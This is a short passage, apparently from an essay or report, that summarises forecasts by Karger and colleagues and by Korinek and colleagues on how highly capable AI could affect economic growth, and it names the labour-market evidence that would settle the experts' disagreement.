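Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI. Under rapid progress, the experts forecast growth of around 4% a year. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15% even though AI does less than half of cognitive work. Even if AI progress sped up, settling the disagreement would therefore also require evidence on how quickly firms reorganise, whether employers cut pay or jobs, and where displaced workers go.
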